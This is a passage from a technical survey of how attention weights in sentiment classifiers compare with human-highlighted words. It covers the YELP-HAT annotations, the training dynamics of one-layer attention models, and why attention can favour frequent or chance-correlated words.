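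Eight people tried two procedures. In the read-first design, they read the whole review, chose a label, and reread the review to highlight words. In the free-style design, they highlighted as they read. They agreed on 73% of phrases in the read-first design and 69% in the free-style design, a difference that means little with eight people. Sen and colleagues chose the read-first design for the main study, in which three people annotated each of 5,000 reviews, producing 15,000 sets of highlights that the paper calls attention maps.

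The highlighting procedure affects what the highlights mean. Someone who has already decided that a review is negative looks for words that support "negative" and may skip the praise. An attention layer assigns its weights before the model predicts a label, so giving weight to evidence on both sides can help the model classify the review.

Sen and colleagues also combined the three annotators' maps of each review. The consensus map keeps only the words that all three marked, and the union map keeps every word that at least one of them marked. In 50-word reviews, each annotator marked 10 to 12 words on average, the consensus map had 5, and the union map had 22. These averages imply that roughly 15 of the 22 words were marked by just one annotator.

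### Similar accuracy, different attention

Sen and colleagues counted reviews with one or two stars as negative and those with four or five as positive, and left out three-star reviews. Two of their networks were LSTMs with additive attention, identical except that one read only from left to right and the other had a second LSTM that read from right to left. The third network used hard word selection, in which one part chose some of the words and another predicted the label from those words alone. Sen and colleagues tuned it to choose about as many words as people did, although it was more accurate with more words.

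They trained and tested the networks separately on reviews of three lengths. The accuracies were:

| | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| One-directional network | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Two-directional network | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Hard word selection | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

They measured word overlap with AUC, where 0.5 is chance level. The ranges in the next table cover the three annotators.

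| | 50 words | 100 words | 200 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator and another | 0.73–0.75 | 0.71–0.74 | 0.69–0.71 |
| One-directional network and one annotator | 0.57–0.59 | 0.57–0.59 | 0.60 |
| Two-directional network and one annotator | 0.69–0.70 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.61 |
| Hard word selection and one annotator | 0.62–0.63 | 0.55 | 0.51–0.52 |
| One-directional network and consensus | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
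| Two-directional network and consensus | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Hard word selection and consensus | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.52 |
| One-directional network and union | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Two-directional network and union | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Hard word selection and union | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

For 50-word reviews, the two-directional network was only 2 points more accurate than the one-directional network, but its attention matched the consensus of the words people highlighted much more closely, with an AUC of 0.79 compared with 0.59.

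Agreement between people is a modest standard for the classifiers to meet. If two people mark 10 and 12 words of a 50-word review, an AUC of 0.73 means they marked about six of the same words. The comparison also somewhat favors the LSTMs, because their attention weights rank every word, while a person's highlights only divide the words into two groups.

The second measure compares parts of speech. Sen and colleagues took as many of the network's top-weighted words as the annotators had marked, counted the nouns, adjectives and so on in both sets, and correlated the two distributions. Randomly chosen words reached a correlation of 0.85 on 50-word reviews, so Sen and colleagues rescaled the score so that random selection scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. The two-directional network scored 0.91, hard word selection 0.66 and the one-directional network 0.54.

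Adjectives made up 24% of the words in the consensus maps and 23% of the bidirectional network's top words. Sen and colleagues report that adjectives make up 2% of all words in the reviews, which would mean people favored them by a factor of twelve. But their figures for the whole corpus add up to 0.32 instead of 1. If the missing part affects all parts of speech equally, the true share of adjectives is about 6%, and they were about four times as common in the consensus maps as in the reviews. This is still a much stronger preference than in the previous section's eye-tracking data, where readers favored adjectives by a factor of about 2 or less.

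The third measure, the cross-sentiment selection rate, uses a lexicon of positive and negative words. For negative reviews, it divides the number of selected positive words by the number of selected negative words, and for positive reviews it does the reverse. For positive reviews of 50 words, all the rates were low, between 0.04 and 0.08. For negative reviews, the rate was 0.20 for people, 0.19 for the two-directional network, 0.44 for hard word selection and 2.28 for the one-directional network. Sen and colleagues say the figure for people means that people selected more positive than negative words, but by the paper's own definition, 0.20 means one positive word for every five negative ones.

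The one-directional network gave high weight to 2.28 times as many positive words as negative words in negative reviews, yet still labelled 91% of all reviews correctly. Sen and colleagues give no ratio for randomly chosen words, so it isn't clear how much of this imbalance comes from the network and how much from the mix of words in negative reviews.

### Why reading direction matters

An LSTM that reads from left to right computes each word's vector from the word itself and the vector before it. The vector for a late word can therefore contain evidence from earlier words, and the classifier can use that evidence by giving the late word a high weight.

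A toy example shows why training may leave the weight there. In the invented review "terrible service at lunch today", only "terrible" expresses sentiment, with a polarity score of −4. If the classifier has no encoder and puts all its weight on "today", it gives "negative" a probability of 0.5, and moving the weight to "terrible" would lower the loss from 0.69 to 0.02. If a left-to-right encoder passes on 90% of each vector's polarity to the next word, "today" has a polarity score of −2.6, and the classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.93 with all its weight on "today". The loss is already 0.07, so moving the weight to "terrible" would lower it very little. If the encoder passed on all of the polarity, moving the weight would not lower the loss at all.

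A bidirectional network joins this vector to one from a second LSTM that reads the text backward. At "today", the second LSTM has not yet reached "terrible". Both LSTMs have read "terrible" only at that word itself, so if each preserves polarity perfectly, "terrible" has a score of −8 and every later word has −4. The informative word stands out again, although attention on "today" would still give the right label.

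Sen and colleagues offer a simpler explanation, that a two-directional network has information from both sides of a word, as people do. They did not test it. If later vectors carry earlier words, that would also help explain the rate of 2.28. One review on the page for Sen and colleagues' *YELP-HAT Dataset*, from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, calls the food good and the service terrible, and later adds "at least the food is good". By the second "good", a left-to-right network has already read "terrible", so the vector for that "good" could push the prediction toward negative. The measure would still count a high weight on it as a positive selection.

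Other studies provide more direct evidence that neutral words can carry sentiment. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, found that a left-to-right LSTM gave 28.6% of its attention on Yelp reviews to punctuation, which made up 11% of the tokens. They suspect that the LSTM's vectors summarise the whole context. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, tested this idea on GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of transformers that also read only from left to right. They found a single direction in the models' internal vectors that tracks sentiment. One model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy on film reviews when they removed this direction at every position, and 36% when they removed it only at commas. A comma can therefore hold much of the evidence in such a model,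 even though people would call a high attention weight on it wrong.

Serrano and Smith conclude that recurrent encoders that read in both directions also learn to spread the signal from a few informative words across many others. They removed the most heavily weighted vectors one after another until a classifier changed its label. With these encoders, they often had to remove a large share of the words. The label changed much sooner with an encoder that mixes in only two neighbors on each side, and sooner still with no encoder. Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021) found in a toy task that longer training can add to the spread (*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*).

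*Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation* (Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the encoder mixed information across words by stacking one, three or five bidirectional LSTM layers under the attention layer, then compared the attention with the Yelp highlights. With more layers, the classifiers performed better but their attention matched the highlights less. Supervising a one-layer network's attention with the highlights improved the match without lowering the F1 score. Both results suggest that the classification labels leave the attention weights largely undetermined, and that the encoder's design helps determine them.

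### Longer reviews

The two-directional network's lead almost disappears in 200-word reviews. Its AUC against the consensus falls from 0.79 to 0.63, 0.03 above the one-directional network's. Its score for parts of speech falls from 0.91 to 0.36, compared with 0.37 for the one-directional network. Sen and colleagues conclude that similarity to people decreases as reviews get longer, but the one-directional network's word overlap did not decrease, because it was low at every length.

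They suggest that long reviews contain more conflicting statements and that the prevailing opinion is harder to find. This may explain why the networks made more errors, but it explains the falling overlap less well, because agreement between annotators dropped by only about 0.04 and people were still 94% accurate. Another possibility is that more positions carry the same evidence in a longer text, so attention can settle on more positions besides the informative word. Serrano and Smith found such wide spreading in classifiers that usually computed attention over hundreds of words. Adding neutral sentences to short reviews could separate the two explanations, because it would make the reviews longer without adding conflicting opinions.

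Hard word selection did worst on long reviews, with an accuracy of 0.77 and no more overlap with the words people highlighted than expected by chance. The part of the network that made the prediction saw only the selected words, so they were the only information it had, even if they look like odd choices to people.

### When annotators disagree

One review calls the appetizers "meh" and the chicken apparently microwaved, then tells anyone who wants a quick meal to "go for it" and everyone else to "look elsewhere". One annotator labelled it positive and highlighted "go for it", another labelled it negative and highlighted "otherwise look elsewhere", and a third chose neither label. Both highlights are reasonable for the labels chosen. A classifier that gave weight to both phrases would take account of the whole recommendation, but it would appear partly wrong when compared with either highlight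 alone.

People who choose the same label for a review also disagree about which words to highlight. They differ on whether to mark single words or whole sentences, whether "I come here often" is praise or neutral, and whether to mark a complaint in a mostly positive review.

If most highlighted words were marked by only one annotator, a high weight on one of those words is an error by the standard of the other two. The choice of map also affects the measured gap between the networks. In 50-word reviews, the two-directional network leads by 0.20 against the consensus map but by only 0.06 against the union map. Words outside the union, about 28 of 50, are the safest to count as wrongly focused on, because no annotator considered them a reason for the label. Soft labels can also keep the disagreement in the training data by recording how the annotators' answers were divided.

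Later users of the collection may not see the hardest cases. *Aligning Human and Machine Attention for Enhanced Supervised Learning* (Chriqui, Yahav and colleagues, 2025) describes it as about 4,500 reviews whose labels all the annotators agreed on, which would exclude the review above. People highlighted about 21% of the words in this set, while BERT gave distinctly high attention to about 5%. A model that concentrates its attention this much will miss many highlighted words even if every word it picks was also highlighted by people.

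Annotator agreement also depends on the task and on what annotators have to do. *Learning to Explain* (2026) reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.84 for film reviews and 0.46 for hate speech. But the film-review annotators were checking rationales that a language model had already written, which makes it easier to agree than when annotators start from unmarked text.

Highlights and eye movements also single out different words. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (2023) compared both with the words that most influenced RoBERTa's predictions on film reviews, using a similar scale. Agreement with the model was 0.46 for highlights and 0.26 for eye movements. Highlights and eye movements agreed with each other at only 0.31.

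## A one-layer classifier followed through training

Zhao and colleagues blamed wrongly focused words on insufficient learning. A classifier with one attention layer and no encoder is small enough to check this claim step by step through training. In such a classifier, training raises an informative word's attention score only after the word has acquired a polarity, and almost stops raising it once the classifier labels its training texts confidently. Attention can therefore stay unfinished because training ended too soon or because the classifier had too few errors left to correct. Longer training helps much more in the first case than in the second.

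### The push on an attention score

Let y be +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. As before, the sentence score is s = Σ_j α_j s_j, and the classifier gives the correct label a probability of σ(ys), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each learned number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, −ln σ(ys). For simplicity, we treat the attention scores a_j as numbers that training changes directly. The push on a_j is its change in one step, before multiplying by the learning rate.

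Raising s by a small amount lowers the loss by y(1 − σ(ys)) times that amount. Raising a_j increases the weight of word j and takes weight from all the others, and the softmax formula gives the net effect on s as α_j(s_j − s). Multiplying the two gives

push on a_j = y (1 − σ(ys)) α_j (s_j − s)

The same expression appears in the gradients that Sun and Lu derive for their classifier. The factor 1 − σ(ys) is the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong label. The factor s_j − s compares the word's polarity with the weighted average for its text, so a word gains attention only if its polarity favors the correct label more than that average does. The factor α_j means that a word with almost no weight gets almost no push. The pushes within a text add up to zero.

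The invented review "the plot was truly dull" is labeled negative, and each word has an attention weight of 0.2. In this example, only "dull" ever acquires a polarity. The table keeps the weights at 0.2 for illustration, but in real training they would shift as soon as the pushes began.

| Polarity of "dull" | Sentence score s | Probability of "negative" | Push on "dull" | Push on each other word |
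|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.4 | 0.60 | 0.128 | −0.032 |
| −6.4 | −1.28 | 0.78 | 0.223 | −0.056 |
| −40 | −8 | 0.9997 | 0.002 | −0.0005 |

When all polarities are 0, the classifier is only guessing, but the attention weights don't move because no word is better than the average. The push to shift weight is strongest when the polarity of "dull" is about −6.4. At −40 the classifier is 99.97% sure of the right label, and the push has fallen to about a hundredth of its peak, even though four fifths of the weight is still on words that contribute nothing.

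Polarity scores, unlike attention scores, start changing right away. The push on s_j is y(1 − σ(ys))α_j, without the comparison to the average, so at the start every word in this review gets a push of −0.1. Positive reviews push "the" and "was" in the opposite direction, which roughly cancels the effect. "Dull" seldom appears in positive reviews, so its polarity keeps falling.

Random starting values can make attention shift away from an informative word at first. If "dull" starts with a polarity of +0.5, the formula gives it a push of −0.042 and each other word a push of +0.010. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2021), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, observed this in a small classifier: the score of an informative word first fell and began to rise only after training had reversed the direction of its vector. If training stopped during this stretch, "dull" would have less weight than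 it started with.

### Word knowledge first, attention second

Snell and colleagues propose this order as a general account of how attention learns. Early in training the attention weights are nearly uniform, and the network learns which words go with which labels from how often they occur together. That knowledge then shifts attention toward the informative words.

To test the account, they trained classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM on six datasets, first in the ordinary way and then with the attention weights frozen at uniform. For each position in the frozen version, they computed the probability the classifier would give the correct label from that position alone, which carries the same information as a polarity score. They counted attention as agreeing with this measure when the word with the highest attention weight in the ordinary classifier ranked in the top 5% of positions. As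 a control, they also trained only the attention layer, with everything else frozen at its random starting values, so that attention had to learn without word knowledge, and compared the result with ordinary attention.

| Dataset | Median length in words | Agreement with word knowledge learned under uniform weights (%) | Agreement with attention learned without word knowledge (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
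| 20 Newsgroups | 183 | 65 | 19 | 5 |
| IMDB film reviews | 181 | 53 | 9 | 5 |
| Amazon reviews | 71 | 52 | 15 | 6 |
| AG News | 40 | 39 | 17 | 6 |
| Stanford film reviews | 16 | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| Yelp reviews | 74 | 18 | 8 | 6 |

On IMDB, word knowledge learned without any help from attention predicts which word gets the most attention in the ordinary classifier about ten times as often as chance. The prediction is much weaker on the Stanford reviews and Yelp. The Stanford sentences are so short that the top 5% is a single word, which makes 20% agreement stronger than it looks, but the two classifiers still had different top words in four sentences out of five. Some of this disagreement is ordinary variation between training runs. When Snell and colleagues retrained the Stanford classifier from another random start, its attention agreed with the original's to the same degree by the time its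 accuracy reached 78%, and its accuracy at the end of training was 84%.

The figures are also the best values during training, because agreement on every dataset rose and then fell. Snell and colleagues left out a seventh dataset, of spam text messages, because the attention from two runs hardly agreed.

The same account explains why attention often focuses on sensible words, although the training objective doesn't directly reward that. It also predicts that attention will fail where word knowledge is hard to acquire. Snell and colleagues tested this by training a network to copy its input, which was always the same 40 words in a new order. Every input and output contained all 40 words, so co-occurrence counts could not show which input word produced which output word. The network sometimes failed to learn this simple task, but it succeeded every time when each example used 40 words drawn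 from 60.

### Training the output layer before attention

The failures in the copying task were occasional, but Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, prove that for one simple task, whether a network can succeed at all depends on the order of learning. The network reads a string of symbols from an alphabet of size d and must determine whether it contains a particular target symbol. It has to discover which symbol is the target from labelled examples. Strings can be any length, and half of them contain the target.

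Their network is a one-layer transformer with a single head. Each symbol has an attention score and an output weight, and the output weight acts as a polarity score. The prediction is the attention-weighted average of the output weights, minus 1, and it should be +1 for strings that contain the target and −1 for the rest. A perfect solution puts almost all attention on the target wherever it occurs, and gives the target an output weight of 2 and every other symbol an output weight of 0.

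Neither layer can do this alone. If attention stays evenly spread, a single target receives a tenth of the weight in a string of 10 symbols and a fiftieth in a string of 50, so no single output weight suits both. If the output weights stay fixed at values chosen without knowing the target, attention has nothing useful to select. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that in each case, for at least one choice of target, the error stays above a fixed level however long training lasts.

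They also prove that updating attention first does not help. Starting from even attention and any output weights chosen without knowledge of the target, they take one gradient step on the attention scores and then allow the best possible output layer. For an alphabet of nine symbols or more, the error again stays above a fixed level for some target. This happens for the reason shown in the first row of the table for "dull". The gradient on an attention score is proportional to the difference between that symbol's output weight and the average, and these differences contain no information about the target until the output layer has learned something.

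The training sequence that works starts with all parameters at zero, takes one step on the output layer and one large step on attention, then trains the output layer until the error is small. The first step gives the target a larger output weight than the other symbols, because the target is more common in positive strings, and the attention step then amplifies this difference. With suitable step sizes, this procedure reaches any desired error for every target. Han and Ghoshdastidar extend the proof from unlimited data to a finite sample whose size grows only slightly faster than the size of the alphabet.

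They tested the sequences on 12,500 training strings from an alphabet of 50 symbols. The table gives accuracy on new strings, averaged over 50 random starts.

| Training sequence | Contains the target | Contains either of two targets | Contains both of two targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both layers together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
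| Attention step, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Output step, then attention step | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Output step, attention step, then output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

On the single-target task, an uninformed attention step lowered accuracy to 0.76, from 0.86 with even attention. The task with both targets, which needs more than one head, is an exception. Han and Ghoshdastidar gave the network four heads and suggest that, with random output weights, some may favor a target symbol by chance, giving attention a useful gradient from the start.

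Ordinary training, which updates both layers at every step, followed the same order. On the single-target task, the output weights separated first, attention began to favor the target at about step 31, and by step 127 it was almost entirely on the target. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar delay in a one-layer transformer that predicts the next token. Its attention parameters barely changed while the rest of the network learned.

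A network stopped at step 31 would have poor accuracy, which would show that it had not trained enough. But in sentiment classification, a plain average of the word vectors already labels most reviews correctly, so accuracy can be high enough to make training look complete when attention has barely begun to learn.

### A proof that attention reaches the informative words

Lu and colleagues prove that, in one setting, attention must eventually settle on the right word if training continues. Each text in this setting consists of m uninformative words and one topic word, which determines the label. Each word has a vector that goes to the classifier and a separate key that the network uses to compute the word's attention score.

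The central step of the proof links the two. It is easiest to follow in the two-label classifier from before, with p for the polarity of the informative word, a for its attention score, α for its weight, and zero for the polarities and attention scores of the m other words. Training pushes p by y(1 − σ(ys))α and pushes a by y(1 − σ(ys))α(1 − α)p. The shared factors cancel, so whenever p changes by a small amount, a changes by (1 − α)p times that amount. Adding up these changes from a start at zero gives

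a + (exp(a) − 1) / m = p² / 2

The label and the size of the error have dropped out, so the attention score of an informative word depends only on how far its polarity p has moved from zero in either direction, and it rises with that distance. Lu and colleagues derive the general version, which replaces p with the length of the word's vector and holds for any classifier after the attention layer.

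With a fixed linear classifier, the usual loss never reaches exactly zero, so training keeps moving the topic word's vector further toward its correct label. As the vector grows, its attention score grows too, and each makes the other grow faster. Lu and colleagues prove that training ends with attention on the topic word in every text and with the loss approaching zero.

The theorem needs several conditions:

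- Every text has exactly one topic word.
- Topic words are so much more frequent than any other single word that training hardly changes the vectors and scores of the rest.
- All attention scores and word vectors start near zero.
- The query, the learned vector that scores the keys, stays fixed.
- The classifier is linear and fixed, and its weight vectors for the different labels are linearly independent, meaning that none is a combination of the others.
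- Gradient descent takes very small steps.

Lu and colleagues expected the result to hold when the classifier is trained too, but a proof appeared difficult, so they ran experiments. With 800 training texts, four topics and 20 uninformative words per text, a fixed classifier, a trainable linear one and a trainable two-layer one all reached 100% accuracy on new texts. In all three, the attention scores of the topic words were about 100 times those of the other words.

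Topic words, however, got lower attention scores with more flexible classifiers. Lu and colleagues explain that a more flexible classifier can correct more of the errors itself, which leaves a weaker signal for training attention. When the task is mostly picking out the right word, they suggest using a simple classifier or freezing the classifier early in training. On the Stanford film reviews, the frozen classifier produced much higher attention scores than the trainable one but was less accurate (76.7% against 79.6%).

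### The same loss with different attention

The theorem describes the limit of endless training. In practice, training stops when the loss or accuracy levels off, and how far attention has moved by then depends on how fast it learns relative to the output layer. If attention learns r times as fast, the right-hand side of the formula becomes r p² / 2. The next table applies this formula to "the plot was truly dull", with the other four words unchanged, at the point where the probability of "negative" reaches 99%.

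| Speed of attention relative to output | Polarity of "dull" | Attention weight on "dull" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −13.8 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −5.1 | 0.90 |
| 100 | −4.6 | 0.999 |

All three classifiers give the correct label the same probability. In the slow one, two thirds of the attention weight is still on "the", "plot", "was" and "truly", and a larger polarity for "dull" compensates. Longer training would move the attention weight only slowly, because the error that drives the updates is nearly zero.

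Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models*, found the same pattern in a one-layer transformer. In their simulations the loss fell to zero at every ratio r they tried. At a ratio of 100 nearly all the attention went to informative tokens, and at 0.01 it stayed close to uniform. They also derived that, while attention is still spread out, the strength of the output layer grows with the logarithm of training time, and the strength of attention grows with r times the square of that logarithm. Training from time 100 to time 10,000 doubles the logarithm and so roughly quadruples the strength of attention, but attention remains very weak if r is 0.01.

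To see why attention settles, the researchers fixed the total weight on informative tokens at various levels and trained only the output layer. In the standard design, which uses a product of two matrices to produce the output, a weight of 0.2 brought the loss close to zero. The benefit of adding more weight mostly disappeared at about 0.4, and attention tended to settle there. With a single output matrix, which learned more slowly, the benefit lasted much longer and attention became sharper. Three years earlier, *On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks*, by the same two researchers, had described attention of this kind as improving quickly at first and faltering later.

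The effect also appears on real text. Vashisht and Ramaswamy trained a one-layer model on the HateXplain posts, setting the learning rate of the attention parameters either equal to that of the other parameters or 30 times as high. The higher rate raised their measure of attention on the words that annotators had marked from 0.027 to 0.31, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on new posts was 55.7% with equal rates and 56.9% with the higher attention rate. The attention weights also became more faithful by the deletion tests, with comprehensiveness rising from 0.40 to 0.48 and sufficiency improving from 0.41 to 0.32.

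This is strong evidence that attention had learned too little in the ordinary model, since the researchers changed only a learning rate and gave the model no information about the marked words. But it does little to show that this made the model less accurate. Both versions labelled about 89% of their training posts correctly but generalized poorly, and sharper attention helped only a little with that. Vashisht and Ramaswamy do not claim that sharper attention improves performance, and they warn against treating it as a trustworthy explanation in high-stakes settings.

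### A scaling factor that changes attention but not accuracy

Sun and Lu reach a similar result by changing a different setting. Their classifier computes the attention score as a_j = (h_j · V) / λ, where the scaling factor λ is a number chosen before training. They tried values from 0.001 to 10,000 and trained all word vectors from random starts. The accuracies on test texts were:

| λ | Stanford reviews, no encoder | Stanford reviews, LSTM | IMDB, no encoder |
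|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.3 | 79.8 | 55.5 |
| 1 | 74.4 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| 10 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 89.2 |
| 100 | 81.2 | 81.1 | 89.3 |
| 10,000 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 89.3 |

Sun and Lu classed a word as positive or negative if it appeared more than three times as often with one label as with the other in the training data, and as neutral if it appeared about equally with both. On the Stanford reviews with λ at 10, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones. With λ at 100, positive words had lower scores than neutral words. Accuracy fell by one point, or about 18 of the 1,821 test sentences, which is little more than the standard error of a single score. They report one random start for each setting.

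The cause is that a word's attention score and polarity score come from the same vector h_j, so training that vector to predict better changes both. When gradient descent updates h_j, the attention score changes by

y (1 − σ(ys)) α_j × [ |V|² (s_j − s) / λ² + (V · W) / λ ]

The part with s_j − s is the push described earlier, and it favors informative words of either polarity. The part with V · W is a side effect. Training moves "wonderful" along W and "dull" against it, so if V points partly along W, the attention score of "wonderful" rises and that of "dull" falls. Raising λ from 10 to 100 divides the useful part by 100 but the side effect by only 10, so the side effect can become the larger of the two.

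The classifier stays accurate because the attention scores at λ = 100 are within about 0.1 of zero, so no word gets much more than 1.2 times the weight of another. In effect, the classifier averages its words and makes up for the lack of selection with larger polarity scores. Sun and Lu also added a training penalty that kept V · W small. With it, positive and negative words generally had higher attention scores than neutral ones even when λ was large, but accuracy did not improve significantly.

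A very small λ causes the opposite failure. Dividing by 0.001 multiplies the differences between scores by 1,000, so one word is likely to receive nearly all the weight before any word has a polarity. This is hard to undo because, by the formula for the push, the chosen word gets none (s_j = s) and neither do the others (α_j is close to 0). Accuracy was 55.3% without an encoder, barely above guessing, and 79.8% with an LSTM, presumably because each LSTM vector also contains information about the surrounding words.

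Even at a good value of λ, a neutral word can end up with most of the weight, because the weights compare words only within one text. In Sun and Lu's example, "is this progress", all three words had negative attention scores, and "progress" received the largest weight only because its score was the least negative. More training would not necessarily change this, since the weights must sum to 1 even when a text has no informative words.

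### When the evidence moves before attention does

Attention that learns slowly carries a further risk in classifiers with an encoder, because the evidence may move to other positions. Snell and colleagues showed this with sequences of 40 numbers, each between 1 and 40, in which the label was positive if the number 1 appeared. They froze the attention weights at uniform and measured how strongly each position alone indicated the positive label.

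Early in training, the strongest evidence was at the 1, followed by the position just after it. After long training, it was at the last position of the sequence, and the evidence at the 1 was no stronger than average. As in the toy review about terrible service, the LSTM passes the evidence on to later positions, and under uniform weights every position that holds it adds to the score.

If attention became free to learn at that point, the formula would push it toward the last position, where s_j − s is largest. People would consider the last number the wrong word to focus on, although the weight on it would be faithful. The experiment exaggerates the danger, because in ordinary training attention can move while the evidence is still at the keyword. But Snell and colleagues also found that agreement rose and then fell on the six real datasets under uniform weights, which suggests that something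 similar happens there. So when an attention layer learns slowly, more training can reduce its agreement with people.

### What the one-layer settings leave out

All these models start with no knowledge of language. Sun and Lu left pretrained word vectors for later work, and Han and Ghoshdastidar start their proof from zeros, though their experiments with random starts gave similar results. A BERT classifier starts with 12 layers of attention already trained on a large amount of text, and only its output layer is new, so the delay described here may not occur.

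Most of the proofs also ignore word order. A classifier that treats a text as a collection of separate words cannot tell "not dull" from "dull", and it has no need for attention on "not". Lu and colleagues tested a version that mixed each pair of neighboring words before the attention layer, and the link between score and vector length still held. They did not test encoders that carry information over long distances.

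The push describes attention scores as if training could set each one separately, but a real network computes them all from shared parameters. Snell and colleagues' network learned to copy 40 words drawn from 60 within 300 training steps, but it always failed when it had to output the words in a fixed scrambled order, even though both tasks required the same word knowledge. Attention can therefore fail because the right pattern of weights is hard for the network to produce. Using several heads can help. When the task was to copy 40 fixed words, a network with eight heads usually succeeded if at least one head had starting values from which it could have learned alone.

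Vashisht and Ramaswamy add that normalization and feedforward layers, which standard transformers place around attention, may change the dynamics in ways their theory does not cover. The same effect of learning speed still appeared in their experiments with a six-layer model on question answering.

Lu and colleagues' theorem assumes that the informative words are far more common than any other word. This is probably its least realistic assumption, since the most common words in restaurant and film reviews are ones like "the" and "and". When Lu and colleagues trained on real film reviews, attention first went to words that were frequent but only loosely tied to a label, and moved to more informative words as training continued.

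## Sentiment classifiers that favour frequent words

On the film reviews Lu and colleagues used, attention eventually shifted away from frequent words, but in a small training set it may never do so. When words are counted in too few texts, a neutral word can look informative by chance, and a common word can outweigh a rare one that is better evidence. Several methods try to correct these errors without human annotators, by computing attention targets from the classifier's own behavior. They raise the scores of small classifiers by a few points and those of pretrained transformers by less. They can reduce a misplaced weight, but they can't reliably detect that a word looks informative only by chance.

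### How chance makes a neutral word look informative

Suppose a training set has as many positive reviews as negative ones, and the word "Tuesday" appears in five of them. The word has nothing to do with sentiment, so each of the five reviews is positive with probability 1/2, independently of the others. All five are positive with probability 1/32 and all five are negative with probability 1/32, so the word appears in only one class with probability 1/16. Of 1,000 such words, about 62 will look like perfect evidence for a label.

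Informative words are scarcer. Suppose the same set has 50 of them, each also in five reviews, and each review has the label the word suggests with probability 0.8. All five reviews share a label with probability 0.8⁵ + 0.2⁵ = 0.33, so about 16 of the 50 words appear in only one class. Nearly four in five of the words that appear in only one class are therefore neutral, and counts alone do not distinguish them from the informative ones.

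The more reviews a neutral word appears in, the less likely those reviews are to all share a label by chance. The probability is 1/2 for a word in two reviews and 1/512 for a word in ten. A larger training set makes existing words more common but also brings in new rare ones, so it reduces the problem without eliminating it.

The classifier lowers its training loss by giving "Tuesday" a polarity, and attention on the word then rises, as in the one-layer classifier of the previous section. The attention weight is faithful, since the classifier does rely on "Tuesday", but it is useless on new reviews. Longer training increases the weight. Attention that stopped learning too early is a different problem, although both are called insufficient learning.

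Wallace and colleagues produced such a link on purpose, as Feng, Lin and Ma (2023) describe in *Perturbation-based Self-supervised Attention for Attention Bias in Text Classification*. They added 50 texts containing the name "James Bond" to the training data of a sentiment classifier, which then often predicted "positive" for texts with that name.

### Why common words can outweigh better evidence

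*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the advantage of common words using the average signed frequency. This is a word's count in positive texts minus its count in negative texts, divided by the total number of words in the training set. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 reviews of 20 words each.

| Word | In positive reviews | In negative reviews | Signed frequency | Share in positive reviews |
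|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 120 | 30 | 0.0045 | 80% |
| the | 600 | 560 | 0.0020 | 52% |
| exquisite | 5 | 0 | 0.00025 | 100% |

"The" has eight times the signed frequency of "exquisite", although its surplus of 40 is about what chance produces. If a neutral word occurs 1,160 times, the difference between its counts in the two classes has a standard deviation of about 34. A rare word cannot match that surplus, however consistently it appears in one class, because its signed frequency cannot exceed its total count.

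Wu and colleagues prove that a single step of gradient descent from a random start moves each word's vector along the output vector W in proportion to the word's signed frequency, plus a small error. After that step, "the" would have about eight times the polarity of "exquisite". They then freeze the word vectors and train only the query V. If training continues forever and the direction of V settles, attention selects the informative word in every text, but it may also select some irrelevant words unless the data meet a further condition.

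This reassuring result assumes that every text has exactly one word that occurs only with that text's label, and that all its other words occur equally often with both labels. This rules out both "the", with its surplus of 40, and "Tuesday", with its five positive reviews.

The experiments also leave out rare words. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on IMDB and Yelp reviews and found that a word's attention score rose with the imbalance of its occurrences between the two labels. But they had first removed punctuation, very common words such as "the", and every token that occurred fewer than 50 times. A neutral word that occurs at least 50 times almost never appears in only one class. Their plots also use the imbalance divided by the word's count, which would rank the rarer "exquisite" above "great". The experiments support the claim that attention finds informative words when data are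 plentiful, but don't test what it does with rare words.

Attention can favour common words even when a model has no label to predict. In the next-token transformer of Chen and colleagues, attention turned first to the most frequent token after a slow start. In an artificial language of four tokens, with frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, attention to the most common token rose from every position between training steps 350 and 550. Attention to it from the other tokens then kept falling, and the cycle repeated with the next most common token. On two collections of real text, attention also went first to tokens such as "the", "a" and blank spaces, and later moved away.

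The theory behind this cycle assumes that each token depends only on the one before it, that one token is much more common than the rest, and that training starts from very small values. Whether sentiment classifiers go through the same cycle is unknown. If they do, stopping in the early phase would leave attention on common words, and more training would help. When attention has settled on a word by coincidence, more training only reinforces the mistake.

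### Fitting wrong labels through uninformative words

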